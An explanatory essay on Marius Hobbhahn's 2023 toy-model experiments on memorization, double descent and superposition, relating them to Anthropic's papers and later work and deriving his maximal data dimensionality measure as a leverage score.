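# Marius Hobbhahn's experiments on memorization and double descent in toy neural networks

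## When does a small network store examples, and when does it store features?

Marius Hobbhahn is an AI safety researcher who was a PhD student at the University of Tübingen in early 2023 and later became chief executive of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization. On 1 and 2 February 2023, he published two posts, *More Findings on Memorization and Double Descent* and *More Findings on Maximal Data Dimension*, on LessWrong, a forum where alignment researchers often share early results. Both came out of the Winter 2022 cohort of SERI MATS, a program that pairs new alignment researchers with mentors.

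A neural network that reproduces its training examples well may have stored them one by one, or it may have learned properties that many examples share and that will also appear in new data. The two are hard to tell apart in a large language model because nobody has a list of the properties it should have learned. Hobbhahn started from two papers in which researchers at the AI company Anthropic avoided this problem by using toy models, very small networks trained on artificial data with known properties.

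### Features and superposition

A network turns each input into lists of numbers, called activations. A list of m numbers is a vector in a space of m dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) treats a network as representing properties of the input, or features, by directions in that space. With word vectors, for example, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives the vector for "queen", so gender corresponds roughly to a direction.

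An m-dimensional space can hold at most m directions at right angles to each other. A network can represent more than m features if their directions overlap, which Elhage and colleagues call superposition. This overlap causes interference, because a readout along one feature's direction also picks up part of any active feature that overlaps with it. How much this matters depends on the sparsity S, the probability that a given feature is zero in a given example.

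Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest case. Two features each equal 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and the network has a single hidden number to store both. If that number is the first feature minus the second, a value of 1 signals the first feature and −1 signals the second. The scheme fails only when both features are active, because they cancel to 0 and the network outputs 0 for both. Its expected squared error is 2p², compared with p for a network that stores the first feature and ignores the second. Storing both is therefore better whenever p is below one half, and at p = 0.001 its expected error is 500 times smaller.

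The network that Elhage and colleagues trained compresses an input x with n features into a hidden vector h with m entries, and then tries to rebuild x:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

W is a matrix of learned weights, and its i-th column is the direction that represents feature i. The transpose of W does the decoding. The vector b is a learned bias, and ReLU is a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The ReLU is essential because when one feature is active and another points partly the opposite way, the second gets a negative reading, which the ReLU removes without adding error. Without the ReLU, the network can do no better than keep m features and drop the rest. In *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026) have since proved the advantage of superposition for a similar network that uses an odd power tᵏ in place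 of the ReLU. When inputs are very sparse and there are many more features than dimensions, the error removed by superposition grows as mᵏ, while the error removed by giving each stored feature its own dimension grows as m.

### The same network on a limited dataset

The 2022 networks trained on an unlimited supply of fresh examples, so they had nothing to memorize. For *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (January 2023), Henighan, Carter and colleagues trained the same kind of network on a fixed set of T examples and varied T. Each example had n = 10,000 features. A feature was zero with probability S = 0.999 and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1, so a typical example had about ten active features. The researchers then scaled each example to length 1. Training minimized the squared difference between x and x′ over 50,000 updates, each using the whole dataset. In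 much of the work, the researchers set m to 2 so that they could plot every hidden vector as a point in the plane.

With few examples, the columns of W look randomly scattered when plotted, while the hidden vectors, one for each training example, form a regular polygon with T corners. With many examples, the regular pattern appears in W instead. Five of its columns form a pentagon, and the network largely does not represent the other 9,995 features. Henighan and colleagues say that with few examples the network uses "data point features", directions that are each useful for only one training example. The pentagon consists of generalizing features, which also help with examples outside the training set.

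Why a polygon? Two random examples in this setup share an active feature in only about one pair in a hundred, so a small dataset consists almost entirely of examples at right angles to each other, with no active features in common. The network can then give each example its own point on a circle. When it decodes a hidden vector, the example that belongs to that point gets the strongest reading and its neighbors on the circle get slightly weaker ones. A negative bias pushes the neighbors below zero, where the ReLU deletes them. For a circle of radius r, exact recovery requires

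r²(1 − cos(2π/T)) = 1

which has a solution for every T. The circle simply has to grow, roughly in proportion to T. This is why, as Henighan and colleagues note, a polygon can hold any number of such examples if the computer has unlimited numerical precision. It also helps that examples never occur together. The network sees one at a time, so two data-point features are never active at once.

Generalizing features lack this protection, because about ten of them are active in every example. If all 10,000 sat on one circle, a hidden vector would be the sum of ten arrows, and no decoder could recover which ten. The loss is lower if the network stores only a few. In a pentagon, each feature has two neighbors at 72 degrees and two more at 144 degrees. The nearer two cause mild positive interference, which a small negative bias can reduce, and the farther two cause negative interference, which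 is harmless. Most examples contain at most one of the five stored features, so these features rarely interfere with each other. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), which studies the same model with equally important features, calls this outcome partial representation: at the lowest achievable loss, the network stores more features than it has dimensions but still leaves some out. In Anthropic's setup it leaves out nearly all of them, and even perfect recovery of five features out of 10,000 would remove only about 0.05 percent of the squared error.

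To follow the change from one arrangement to the other, Henighan and colleagues needed a number. Elhage and colleagues had already defined the dimensionality of a feature, the share of a hidden dimension that it has to itself, and the 2023 paper applies the same formula to a training example:

D_i = ‖h_i‖² / Σ_j (ĥ_i · h_j)²

Here h_i is the hidden vector of example i, ĥ_i is the same vector scaled to length 1, and the sum runs over all T examples, including i. The denominator measures how much the whole dataset extends along example i's direction. If three hidden vectors of length 1 are at 120 degrees to one another, each has an overlap of 1 with itself and −½ with each of the others, so the denominator is 1 + ¼ + ¼ = 3/2 and the dimensionality is 2/3. This equals m/T because the three examples share two dimensions equally. The same holds for larger regular polygons in the plane, where the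 squared overlaps add to T/2.

In the experiment the examples followed m/T closely while datasets were small, and the features had dimensionalities near zero. In large datasets five features stood out and everything else was low. Those five fell noticeably short of the 2/5 that a clean pentagon would give, which Henighan and colleagues put down to the small leftover contributions of the other 9,995 features to the denominator. Shi and colleagues add a caution about the measure itself: it describes geometry and does not show whether a decoder can recover anything. (Hobbhahn's second post works with a variant, the maximal data dimensionality D*.)

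### Double descent without label noise

Between the two regimes, the network gets worse at reconstructing new examples. For each dataset size, Henighan and colleagues trained four networks on different random datasets, and the average test loss had a clear bump at the transition. They identify this as double descent, a pattern in which test error falls, rises and then falls again as data, model size or training time grows.

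Double descent is most familiar from experiments on model size. Classical statistics predicts that test error falls and then rises as a model gains parameters, with the rise starting around the interpolation threshold, where the model can just fit its training data exactly. In double descent, test error falls again beyond that point. Belkin and colleagues brought it to wide attention in 2019, though *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces it back at least to work by Opper and colleagues in 1989. When the model is fixed and the dataset grows, there can be a range around the threshold where more data makes the model worse.

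Rylan Schaeffer, motivated by the Anthropic paper, explains the linear regression case geometrically. Near the threshold, the training data tend to vary very little in some direction. To fit the data exactly, the model needs very large weights along that direction, so its predictions are badly wrong for new examples that vary more along it.

Noise in the training labels usually makes the peak higher, according to earlier experiments described in *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations* (2025). Anthropic's toy model has no label noise, because its target is the input itself. Henighan and colleagues treat the error from compression as the equivalent of noise. No linear map can compress 10,000 features into two numbers without loss, so some error is unavoidable however good the weights are. This agrees with Schaeffer's general condition for double descent,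 which requires only that the best possible model of the given kind still makes errors.

The bump also appeared in networks with more than two dimensions. Henighan and colleagues varied m and T together and found regions where a larger network or a larger dataset hurt performance. In networks with m = 4, longer training and weaker weight decay (a penalty on large weights) each raised the bump, while very strong weight decay removed it. Hobbhahn later found double descent in several other small networks. These results don't show that double descent occurs in large models, and *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) points out that it generally does not appear in studies of how language models improve with scale.

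### How much data the features need

Adam Jermyn, then an independent researcher, repeated the two-dimensional experiment, and his results appear alongside the paper. He found the same progression from polygon to pentagon with an unclear stretch in between, but at different dataset sizes. The unclear stretch began at about 100 examples in his networks and about 700 in Anthropic's, and generalizing features appeared at 20,000 examples in his and 5,000 in Anthropic's. His test loss in the unclear stretch reached 5,000, while Anthropic's peaked near 1.01. Every example has length 1, so a network that outputs only zeros scores exactly 1. Anthropic's networks did slightly worse than that in this range, and Jermyn's did thousands of times worse. Neither side found the cause. Henighan and colleagues suspected a difference in training settings but did not pursue it, because they cared about whether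 the transition existed and not exactly where it occurred. That is reasonable for a toy problem, but the boundaries in the original plots are only approximate.

Jermyn also asked what sets the dataset size at which generalizing features appear. If they appear because weight decay eventually penalizes the polygon too heavily, stronger weight decay should make them appear at smaller sizes, but it did not. The other possibility was that the network needs to see each feature several times, alongside different features, before it can separate that feature from the examples that contain it. A feature appears about T(1 − S) times in a dataset, so the necessary T should then grow as 1/(1 − S). Jermyn trained networks at very different sparsities, and in each case the change came once every feature had appeared roughly 10 times. At S = 0.999 that means about 10,000 examples, which is between Anthropic's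 figure and his own. The rule fit less well in networks with more hidden dimensions, and Jermyn did not think it was the full explanation.

A network can also learn features and memorize an example at the same time. Jermyn included one example five times in a dataset of 30,000, which is large enough for the network to learn five features arranged as a pentagon. The network used one corner for the repeated example and learned four features instead of five. His rough argument for when this happens compares the gains from learning a feature and memorizing an example. Learning a feature helps on the T(1 − S) examples that contain it. Memorizing an example that occurs R times helps with its n(1 − S) active features each time. The factor (1 − S) cancels, so memorization helps more when R exceeds some multiple of T/n. This threshold was about 0.4T/n in the larger datasets he tested, but in smaller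 ones the network needed more repeats than the argument predicts.

### The July 2023 revision

The middle regime worried the Anthropic team because the network seemed to be storing neither examples nor features there. Jermyn, Olah and Henighan returned to it in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023*, informal notes that the team asked readers to treat like remarks at a lab meeting. They concluded that the regime was partly an artifact of failed optimization. When they trained networks at various learning rates and kept the best, the memorizing solution had the lowest training loss up to about 500,000 examples, and the generalizing solution had the lowest beyond that. The two loss curves cross at that point, so the best solution changes abruptly and the slope of the minimum loss jumps, which physicists call a first-order phase transition.

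Elhage and colleagues had already found two-dimensional networks much harder to train than three-dimensional ones, and had fitted each model several times to get clean results. Incomplete training can still mislead researchers. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a network with 20 features and 20 hidden dimensions, enough to give each feature its own dimension. At a sparsity of 0.99, about 82 percent of the features appeared to be in superposition after 1,500 training steps, but none did after 8,000. Sparse features appear in few training batches, so the network learns them slowly, and a network that hasn't finished training can look like one that uses superposition.

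The revision changes the meaning of Jermyn's rule. If the July networks had the same sparsity as the January ones, each feature appears about 500 times in a dataset of 500,000 examples. Ten appearances is then roughly when ordinary training finds the generalizing solution, long before that solution becomes the best fit to the training data. Between those two points, a better optimizer would have produced a network that memorized more. Because the comparison is about training loss, it doesn't establish how much of the bump in test loss was also due to poor optimization. Jermyn, Olah and Henighan expect such optimization failures to be much less common in realistic models, which have far more hidden dimensions.

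They also found that the memorizing solution changes as the dataset grows. Up to about 1,000 examples, the network stores them individually. Between that size and the transition, it increasingly stores clusters of examples that share features, in arrangements with a fine structure of triangles. They attribute this to the geometry of the data: examples in a small dataset are very probably all at right angles to each other, which allows exact memorization, while correlations between examples in a larger dataset prevent it. The boundary must be gradual, because with the January settings an example in a dataset of 1,000 already shares a feature with about ten others.

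### What counts as memorization

A direction that represents a cluster of similar examples is hard to classify as either kind of feature, and readers had already questioned the distinction when the January paper came out. In an online discussion, one reader doubted that the polygon solution was "more memorizing" than the pentagon. The reader argued that when T is smaller than n, the data fit two descriptions equally well. They could come from n sparse features, one for each input coordinate, or from a smaller set of T features that each occur in a single example. The experimenters know the first description is true because they generated the data, but the network is trained only on the data itself. The first description also allows little sharing between examples when they barely overlap.

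Chris Olah, the senior author of the paper, replied that in this setup the solution based on input features gets a lower test loss and is the only one that beats chance. He granted that the other hypothesis is very reasonable given only a small training set, and that other sources of data could look the same in a small sample but generalize differently. He defended the toy model with what he said was an intuition about natural data. He thinks language models probably have features for particular people, restaurants and street intersections, many of which occur less than once in 10 million tokens, and that text that repeats within a huge dataset can put a model back in the small-data regime.

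I think the objection is right about what a network could infer, but Olah's reply holds for this experiment, where the true features are known.

 

The same discussion considered whether a language model that can recite the Bible has memorized it. One participant would say the model has learned a feature, because a verse that appears in many documents is a real property of the data. This participant would use "memorization" only when the training set differs from the distribution it was drawn from. Olah used the word more neutrally, to mean quoting long passages verbatim, and imagined a feature that responds to one exact sequence of words and predicts the next word.

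Another participant pointed to counterfactual memorization, a measure from Zhang and colleagues of how much worse a model does on a document when that document is missing from its training data. A list of random identifiers would score high, and a page that repeats the word "the" would score low. Near-duplicates cause trouble because removing one copy changes little while the others remain. All similar documents could be removed together, but as "similar" grows broader, the test increasingly measures generalization. Schaeffer rejects the opposition between memorization and generalization, arguing that solutions which memorize their training data can generalize and often do. In the toy model, the polygon solution does not generalize, because an example's direction carries almost no information about any other example.

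## What did Hobbhahn find when he changed the network and the loss?

Hobbhahn's first post begins with a smaller copy of Anthropic's experiment. He kept the two hidden dimensions and scaled each example to length 1, but he used 1,000 features instead of 10,000 and a sparsity of 0.99 instead of 0.999. The hidden vectors and the columns of W went through the same progression as in the original. The test loss peaked at a dataset size exactly 10 times smaller, which he attributed to the smaller number of features.

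The change in sparsity is the likelier cause. The average number of active features per example, n(1 − S), is 10 in both setups. But Jermyn's rule of about 10 appearances per feature puts the transition at T ≈ 10/(1 − S), which doesn't depend on n and gives about 10,000 examples at Anthropic's sparsity and about 1,000 at Hobbhahn's. Hobbhahn's run can't be used to tell the two explanations apart because he cut n and raised 1 − S by the same factor, as he noted in a comment published alongside the paper by Henighan and colleagues.

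### Three parts of a transformer

Hobbhahn wanted to know whether the same transition occurs in networks that more closely resemble parts of a transformer, the design behind today's language models. A transformer carries a vector, the residual stream, from layer to layer. Attention layers move information between tokens (words or word fragments). MLP blocks work on one token at a time. They expand the vector into a larger set of neurons, apply a ReLU or a similar function, and compress the result back into the residual stream. A final layer turns the last vector into a score for each token in the vocabulary. Hobbhahn speculated that memorization happens mostly outside attention, so he built toy versions of the other parts.

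His bottleneck is the network from the Anthropic papers, which squeezes many dimensions into few. His MLP block has separate weights for its two layers, with the ReLU between them:

x′ = W₂ ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

Hobbhahn's network had no ReLU on its final layer, and he trained it with cross-entropy instead of squared error. Cross-entropy turns the outputs into probabilities and penalizes the network for assigning a low probability to the correct answer, which here was the position of the largest entry in the input.

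The test loss had a second peak in all three settings. In the MLP block, Hobbhahn also varied hidden size and dataset size together, and the transition spanned several hidden sizes, much as in Anthropic's results. Test accuracy rose above chance beyond the transition.

The plotted points in the MLP block formed horseshoes around the transition. Hobbhahn explains these as circles shifted by the bias. Because the ReLU sets negative values to zero, only a quarter of a circle centered on the origin would survive intact. A positive bias moves the circle toward the region where both coordinates are positive, so more of it survives. His plots fit this account, since the activations included both positive and negative values before the network added the bias, and the bias was always positive.

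The MLP plots for small datasets also contain rectangles around the origin, which come from the network's random starting weights. With few examples, many features never occur. At a sparsity of 0.99, a dataset of 50 examples leaves out about 60 percent of them. The data don't affect the weights for those features, so the weights keep the pattern of their random starting values. PyTorch, the software library, draws these values uniformly by default, which fills a rectangle in a two-dimensional plot. When Hobbhahn drew them from a Gaussian distribution instead, the rectangles became circles.

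Near the transition, the final layer caused the columns of W₁ to lie along a square, while the hidden vectors formed a sort of rose and W₂ formed a circle. Initialization does not explain the square, which also appeared when Hobbhahn started from normally distributed weights. It also appeared when he used the whole input as the target instead of a single correct answer. Using two separate weight matrices does not explain it either, because the original bottleneck network still formed circles with them.

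The circle is easier to understand than the square. The score for an answer is the inner product of the hidden vector with that answer's row of W₂, plus a bias. If all the rows have length r, the inner product is r‖h‖cos θ, where θ is the angle between the row and the hidden vector, so apart from the bias, the answer whose row is closest in direction to the hidden vector scores highest. Hobbhahn followed three examples through this step, and each time the correct answer scored highest after he added the bias. He had only a likely explanation for the square, which started from the fact that each example has about ten active features and there are fewer examples than features. He thought the pattern was a special case that probably does not occur in real models.

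### How regular is the transition?

Hobbhahn found double descent in three architectures and with two loss functions. His networks switched from memorization to general features at the same dataset size with different random seeds. He described the network as "confused" between the two. His main conclusion was that the switch seems "very regular and predictable" if you know the sparsity and the number of features.

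Anthropic's July 2023 revision suggests that much of this regularity comes from the training procedure, which stopped finding the memorizing solution long before that solution was no longer the best fit. With the same optimizer, schedule and sparsity, training may fail at about the same dataset size each time. Hobbhahn had noticed that the learning-rate schedule made a difference, and that his replication of the 2022 superposition results looked quite different when the bias did not start at zero. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) had already trained networks that reached the same loss with very different internal solutions, depending only on the learning rate or the starting bias.

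The word "confused" fits the test loss but probably not the mechanism. Better-trained networks in the middle range store orderly clusters, even if these work badly on new data. Hobbhahn's networks may have been less orderly because their training had not found that solution. The July search covered only the bottleneck network, so it is unclear how much of the peak in the MLP block and the final layer comes from poor optimization.

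### How much can a bottleneck store?

Hobbhahn next measured how many items a bottleneck can store. He varied the hidden size, the number of features, their sparsity and their importance, which is the weight on each feature's error in the loss. When importance was unequal, it fell exponentially from 1 for the first feature to 1/100 for the last. To measure accuracy, he fed the trained network one-hot vectors, which are all zeros except for a single 1, and checked whether the largest output was in the same position as the 1.

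With dense inputs and unequal importance, the network could reproduce only about as many one-hot vectors as it had neurons. Sparser inputs improved both loss and accuracy. Equal importance made the loss worse but the accuracy better. This is because a network with unequal importance can neglect features that hardly affect its loss, but all features count toward accuracy. When Hobbhahn trained on noiseless one-hot vectors with equal importance, the network could store a practically unbounded number of items.

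Numerical precision sets the limit for the two-dimensional polygon. The correct item's reading is r², exactly 1 more than its neighbors' readings. For T items, r² is about T²/(2π²), or roughly 5 million when T is 10,000. At about 18,000 items, r² reaches 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, above which 32-bit floating-point numbers cannot represent every whole number. Weight decay may stop training from reaching such a large radius.

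The maximum number of distinguishable vectors grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Shi and colleagues show that if each of m coordinates lies between −R and R, and values must differ by at least δ to be distinguishable, there are at most (1 + 2R/δ)ᵐ distinguishable vectors. With R = 1 and δ = 0.01, that is about 40,000 vectors in two dimensions and more than 10²³ in ten.

Hobbhahn inferred that if real text is fairly sparse, even GPT-2 small, a language model with about 125 million parameters, could store millions of concepts in its residual stream. His accuracy test supports this only weakly, because it presents one concept at a time and real text would activate many at once. Shi and colleagues describe a proof by Garg and colleagues that, for a single linear readout to work for every combination of active features, the width must grow only with the logarithm of the number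 of possible features, but nearly with the square of the number active together. Ten times as many active features therefore need nearly a hundred times the width, up to logarithmic factors, though nonlinear decoders can need less.

The loss function also affects how much a network can store. An MLP block trained with squared error reconstructed one-hot vectors poorly when it had far fewer neurons than examples. With cross-entropy, a small hidden size did not meaningfully limit reconstruction. Hobbhahn attributes this to cross-entropy only requiring the correct output to be larger than the others, while squared error requires the outputs to have the right values.

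### Undoing a random projection

MLP blocks in transformers are usually much wider than the residual stream, so Hobbhahn also asked how much they can extract from a compressed vector. He multiplied each input x by a fixed random matrix E to get a shorter vector Ex, then trained an MLP block on Ex to reconstruct x, reproduce Ex, or output E′x, where E′ is a second random matrix. Jermyn and colleagues had used the first and third tasks, and Chris Olah suggested the third to Hobbhahn.

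When the target was x, the size of the bottleneck hardly mattered. Performance depended on the number of hidden neurons, and the network needed roughly as many neurons as features. Results were similar when the target was E′x. Reproducing Ex was easier because the network did not have to work out which features the vector contained, but it still could not recover every input.

Jermyn and colleagues had found the same threshold with an unlimited supply of fresh data. They used 512 features and a 64-dimensional bottleneck, and the loss fell as they added neurons up to about 512, then barely improved. In their most interpretable networks, nearly every feature had its own neuron with a negative bias. The random projection always mixes some interference from other features into the reading for each one, and the bias keeps the neuron from activating when the reading is weak enough to be only interference.

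A bottleneck does become the limit if it is narrow enough. Jermyn and colleagues cite a result from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse vectors from few measurements. It says that exact recovery requires a bottleneck at least about as large as the number of active features times a logarithmic factor. Their networks changed gradually as the average number of active features approached the size of the bottleneck. Hobbhahn's examples had 1,000 features at a sparsity of 0.99, so only about 10 were active in each, and his accuracy test used one active feature.

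Hobbhahn suspected that the block needs so many neurons because it has to compute something, whereas a bottleneck only has to store. Adler and Shavit later proved a gap of this kind in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024). For a broad class of tasks, including permutations and pairwise logical operations, computing F features takes at least on the order of √(F log F) neurons, while representing them can take as few as log F. For a million features, that is roughly 4,000 neurons against 20, ignoring constant factors.

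Even 4,000 is far below one neuron per feature. Adler and Shavit give a construction that comes close to their bound, but their tasks differ from Hobbhahn's, and the bound applies to a network design that must handle every task in a family, so their numbers do not apply directly to his networks. Still, his threshold may partly reflect the solutions that training with squared error tends to produce. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) in which 50 neurons had to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features. With squared error, the network applied it to half of the features and ignored the rest. When the researchers penalized the fourth power of the error instead, the network spread each feature over five to seven shared neurons.

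### Reading a lookup table from the weights

Hobbhahn also tried to read what a memorizing network had stored. In the simplest case, an MLP block with 10 neurons learned 20 one-hot inputs without noise. Multiplying W₁ by a one-hot vector picks out one column, so each column holds the weights for one item. A made-up network with four items, two neurons and a first bias of (1, 1) shows how the rest works.

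| Item | Column of W₁ | After first bias and ReLU | Row of W₂ | Second bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (2, 1) | (1, 0) | −1 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (1, 2) | (0, 1) | −1 |
| 3 | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | 1 |
| 4 | (0, −1) | (1, 0) | (0, −1) | 1 |

Item 3 has the hidden vector (0, 1). Multiplying this by each row of W₂ and adding the second bias gives outputs of −1, 0, 1 and 0, so the third output is the largest. Without the first bias, the ReLU would have turned items 3 and 4 into the same vector, (0, 0). The biases in Hobbhahn's networks had similar roles. The first lifted the activations just above zero, and the second evened out the outputs, although he found its role less clear.

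This kind of reading fails when examples are not orthogonal. If an example has ten active features, its hidden vector before the bias and ReLU is the sum of ten columns, and each column is shared with every other example that has its feature. With 500 examples at a sparsity of 0.99, each column contributes to about five examples. No column is the entry for a single example, and Hobbhahn found no way to turn such weights back into a readable table.

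He considered a shortcut that compares hidden vectors by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them. In a cross-entropy network that had memorized all 20 items perfectly, the similarities were very close to 1, although they might be expected to be low if a network memorizes by giving each example its own direction. A large bias could cause this. If the first bias were (10, 10), items 1 and 3 in the table above would have the hidden vectors (11, 10) and (9, 10), with a cosine similarity of 0.995. The second bias can subtract the shared part, so the network would still tell the items apart perfectly. Cross-entropy tends to produce large activations when weight decay is low, which makes the problem worse.

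### From concepts to bits

Hobbhahn speculated that with better estimates of sparsity and importance in real models, researchers might derive scaling laws for the number of concepts a network has learned. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured capacity without identifying any concepts. They calculated how many fewer bits it takes to encode a dataset using the trained model. To rule out generalization, they trained small transformers on random sequences of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each sequence contains 704 bits. As the dataset grew, the amount stored rose and then leveled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Their 6.86-million-parameter model stored about 25 million bits, or about 36,000 sequences.

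Numerical precision mattered much less than in the ideal polygon. Doubling each parameter's precision from 16 to 32 bits raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. On real text, double descent began when the dataset contained more information than the model could store. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model that can no longer store examples separately has to share information between them, which makes it generalize. Hobbhahn's explanation is similar, but it uses the frequency of features instead of capacity in bits.

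Neither the figure nor the explanation applies in every setting. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, applied a similar measurement to small transformers trained on random labels and got about 0.785 bits per parameter. On modular arithmetic, some of their models generalized immediately even though they had more than enough capacity to memorize the training set. As in the July revision, a network's capacity did not determine which solution training produced. Larger models memorized first and generalized later. The size at which this delay appeared correlated with the size at which memorizing random labels became faster than learning the arithmetic.

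A network can also memorize and generalize at the same time. In *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) analyze data in which most labels follow a rule and the rest are random. With enough spare capacity, the same model can learn the rule and recall the random labels, although how well it does both depends on its design and on regularization.

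Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, come closer to the kind of law Hobbhahn had in mind. They trained a version of Anthropic's toy model on fresh data and used weight decay to control how much superposition it had. With little superposition, the loss depended on the total frequency of the features the network left out. With strong superposition, the network represented all the features, and the loss came mainly from their overlaps. The average squared overlap between many evenly spread directions in m dimensions is about 1/m, and the loss fell in the same proportion. Across four families of open language models, Liu and colleagues found that the part of the loss that depends on width fell as m to the power −0.91 ± 0.04. They treated each token in the vocabulary as one feature. Shi and colleagues caution that a matching exponent does not establish what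 causes the loss to fall throughout the network.

If this account is right, Hobbhahn's proposed count of concepts will be hard to get from loss curves. Under strong superposition, the exponent stays near 1 for a wide range of feature frequencies and changes only when the frequencies fall off steeply. Changing the average number of active features raises or lowers the whole curve but doesn't change its exponent. Networks that have learned very different numbers of concepts could therefore improve with width at the same rate.

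## Can one number pick out the memorized examples?

Outside toy models, researchers do not know a network's true features, but they do know its training examples. In a comment published alongside the paper by Henighan and colleagues, Chris Olah therefore proposed measuring how much room a real network gives each example. The ordinary dimensionality is not well suited to this. Even a memorized example probably activates some features that it shares with others, and the overlap lowers its score. Olah's variant, the maximal data dimensionality, uses the direction along which the example stands out most:

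D*_i = sup_v (v · h_i)² / Σ_j (v · h_j)²

Here sup_v means the largest value over all directions v. The numerator is the squared reading of example i along v, and the denominator is the sum of the squared readings of all training examples, including i. A score of 1 means that along some direction, example i has a nonzero reading and every other example has a reading of zero.

Olah tried this on a network with one hidden layer of 512 units, trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Most training examples scored about the same, with a few outliers at both ends. The highest scores were almost 100 times the typical one and tended to belong to odd-looking digits. Olah was tempted to think the network had memorized these digits as special cases, but he called the evidence far from conclusive.

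If he was right, D* is a simple form of mechanistic anomaly detection, which means noticing when a model reaches its output for a different reason than usual. A network might recognize most sevens by their strokes, but recognize one strange seven by a mechanism it uses for no other image. Both get the label "7", so the difference is visible only in the activations. Hobbhahn studied D* partly because he thought the same kind of check might detect backdoors.

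Olah warned that superposition could make special cases hard to detect. In the online discussion of the paper, he explained that a detector has to distinguish a direction reserved for one example from an unusual combination of ordinary features. Another participant thought it might be enough to notice that something atypical was active, without identifying the feature. D* is closer to the second idea because it doesn't require a list of features.

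### The best direction has a formula

For *More Findings on Maximal Data Dimension*, Hobbhahn used gradient-based optimization to search for the best v for each example separately. For 50,000 MNIST examples, this took roughly 5 hours in sequence and 60 seconds in parallel on a GPU. He warned that stopping the search too early produces a curve that looks interpretable but leads to wrong conclusions.

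The maximum has an exact formula, so the search is unnecessary. Padmanabhan, Woodruff and Zhang (2023), in *Computing Approximate ℓₚ Sensitivities*, define the same ratio for the rows of a data matrix and identify it as the leverage score. Statisticians have long used leverage scores to find outliers in regression data, as *Efficient Data-Driven Leverage Score Sampling Algorithm for the Minimum Volume Covering Ellipsoid* (2024) notes.

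The derivation is short. Let H = Σ_j h_j h_jᵀ, so that the denominator is vᵀHv. If H has an inverse, substitute u = H^(1/2) v. The ratio becomes

(u · H^(−1/2) h_i)² / ‖u‖²

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is largest when u points along H^(−1/2) h_i, and its value there is the squared length of that vector:

D*_i = h_iᵀ H⁻¹ h_i

If the hidden vectors don't span the whole space, H has no inverse, so the pseudoinverse H⁺ replaces H⁻¹. H⁺ inverts H only within the space that the hidden vectors span.

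Take two examples with hidden vectors h_1 = (1, 0) and h_2 = (1, 1). Their ordinary dimensionalities are 0.5 and 0.8, because the vectors overlap. But both have a D* of 1, because each has a nonzero dot product with some direction that is orthogonal to the other. For the first example that direction is (1, −1), and for the second it is (0, 1). If a third example has the same hidden vector as the first, the D* of those two falls to ½ each, while the second example's stays at 1.

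The scores add up to 2 in both cases, which is the number of dimensions that the hidden vectors span. *Uniform Sampling for Matrix Approximation* (Cohen, Lee and colleagues, 2014) shows that leverage scores always sum to the rank of the matrix and that none exceeds 1. With 512 hidden units, the rank is at most 512, so the average D* across 50,000 examples is at most 512/50,000, or about 0.01. If a typical digit in Olah's network scored near the average, the strangest ones were close to the maximum of 1.

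The fixed total also explains a check that Hobbhahn learned from Olah. He added up the scores and compared the sum with the number of hidden neurons that the ReLU had not permanently set to zero. The rank of H cannot exceed this number and usually equals it when there are many more examples than neurons. Since an unfinished search can only underestimate a score, every score is correct if the sum reaches the rank. If the sum is only close, the smallest scores could still be far off, because errors in them hardly change the total. This may matter for a result that puzzled Hobbhahn. When he varied the random seed, the low end of the curve stopped at about 0.01 for one network and went down to 0.0001 for another. He suspected an implementation problem or a quirk of the measure, and computing the formula directly would show which.

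Olah had also remarked that D* is closely related to the log-likelihood of an example under a Gaussian fitted to the activations. The relation is exact for a Gaussian centered at zero with covariance H/T, where the log-likelihood of h_i is a constant minus T·D*_i/2. A high score therefore means that the hidden vector is improbable given the overall spread of the others.

An anomaly detector would also need to score new examples, and one reader of the Anthropic paper asked to see the curve for MNIST images outside the training set. The formula covers this case. Let s be hᵀH⁻¹h for a new example, with H computed from the training set alone. An identity that Padmanabhan and colleagues give implies that the example would score s/(1 + s) if it were added to the training set.

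### An outlier need not be memorized

D* is linked to memorization. Suppose the hidden layer is fixed and the output layer, which has no biases, is fitted by least squares. By a standard result in regression, the error on training example i is then (1 − D*_i) times the error the model would make on it if fitted without it. The model therefore fits an example with a D* of 1 exactly, whatever its label. If D* is 0.01, including the example in training reduces the error on it by only 1 percent. This resembles counterfactual memorization, which also compares training with and without an example. But the result applies only to the output layer, and Hobbhahn trained both layers of his digit classifiers together with cross-entropy.

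Memorized examples can have low scores. When a two-dimensional toy model stores T examples as a regular polygon, each has a D* of 2/T, so if the network perfectly memorizes 1,000 examples this way, each scores only 0.002. Superposition hides the memorization here, as Olah feared, because the network reads out the examples with a bias and a ReLU, while D* measures only what can be read out linearly.

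Repetition lowers the score too. If an example occurs k times with the same hidden vector, no copy can score above 1/k. A model is more likely to memorize a passage that appears a thousand times in its training data, yet each copy would score at most 0.001.

An example can also have a high score without being memorized. If the hidden vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, every example scores 1. Random weights can produce such vectors if the layer has at least as many units as there are examples. Scores can also be 1 when the hidden vectors are nearly identical. For example, h_1 = (1, 0) and h_2 = (1, 0.001) both score 1, although ordinary weights in the next layer would hardly distinguish them.

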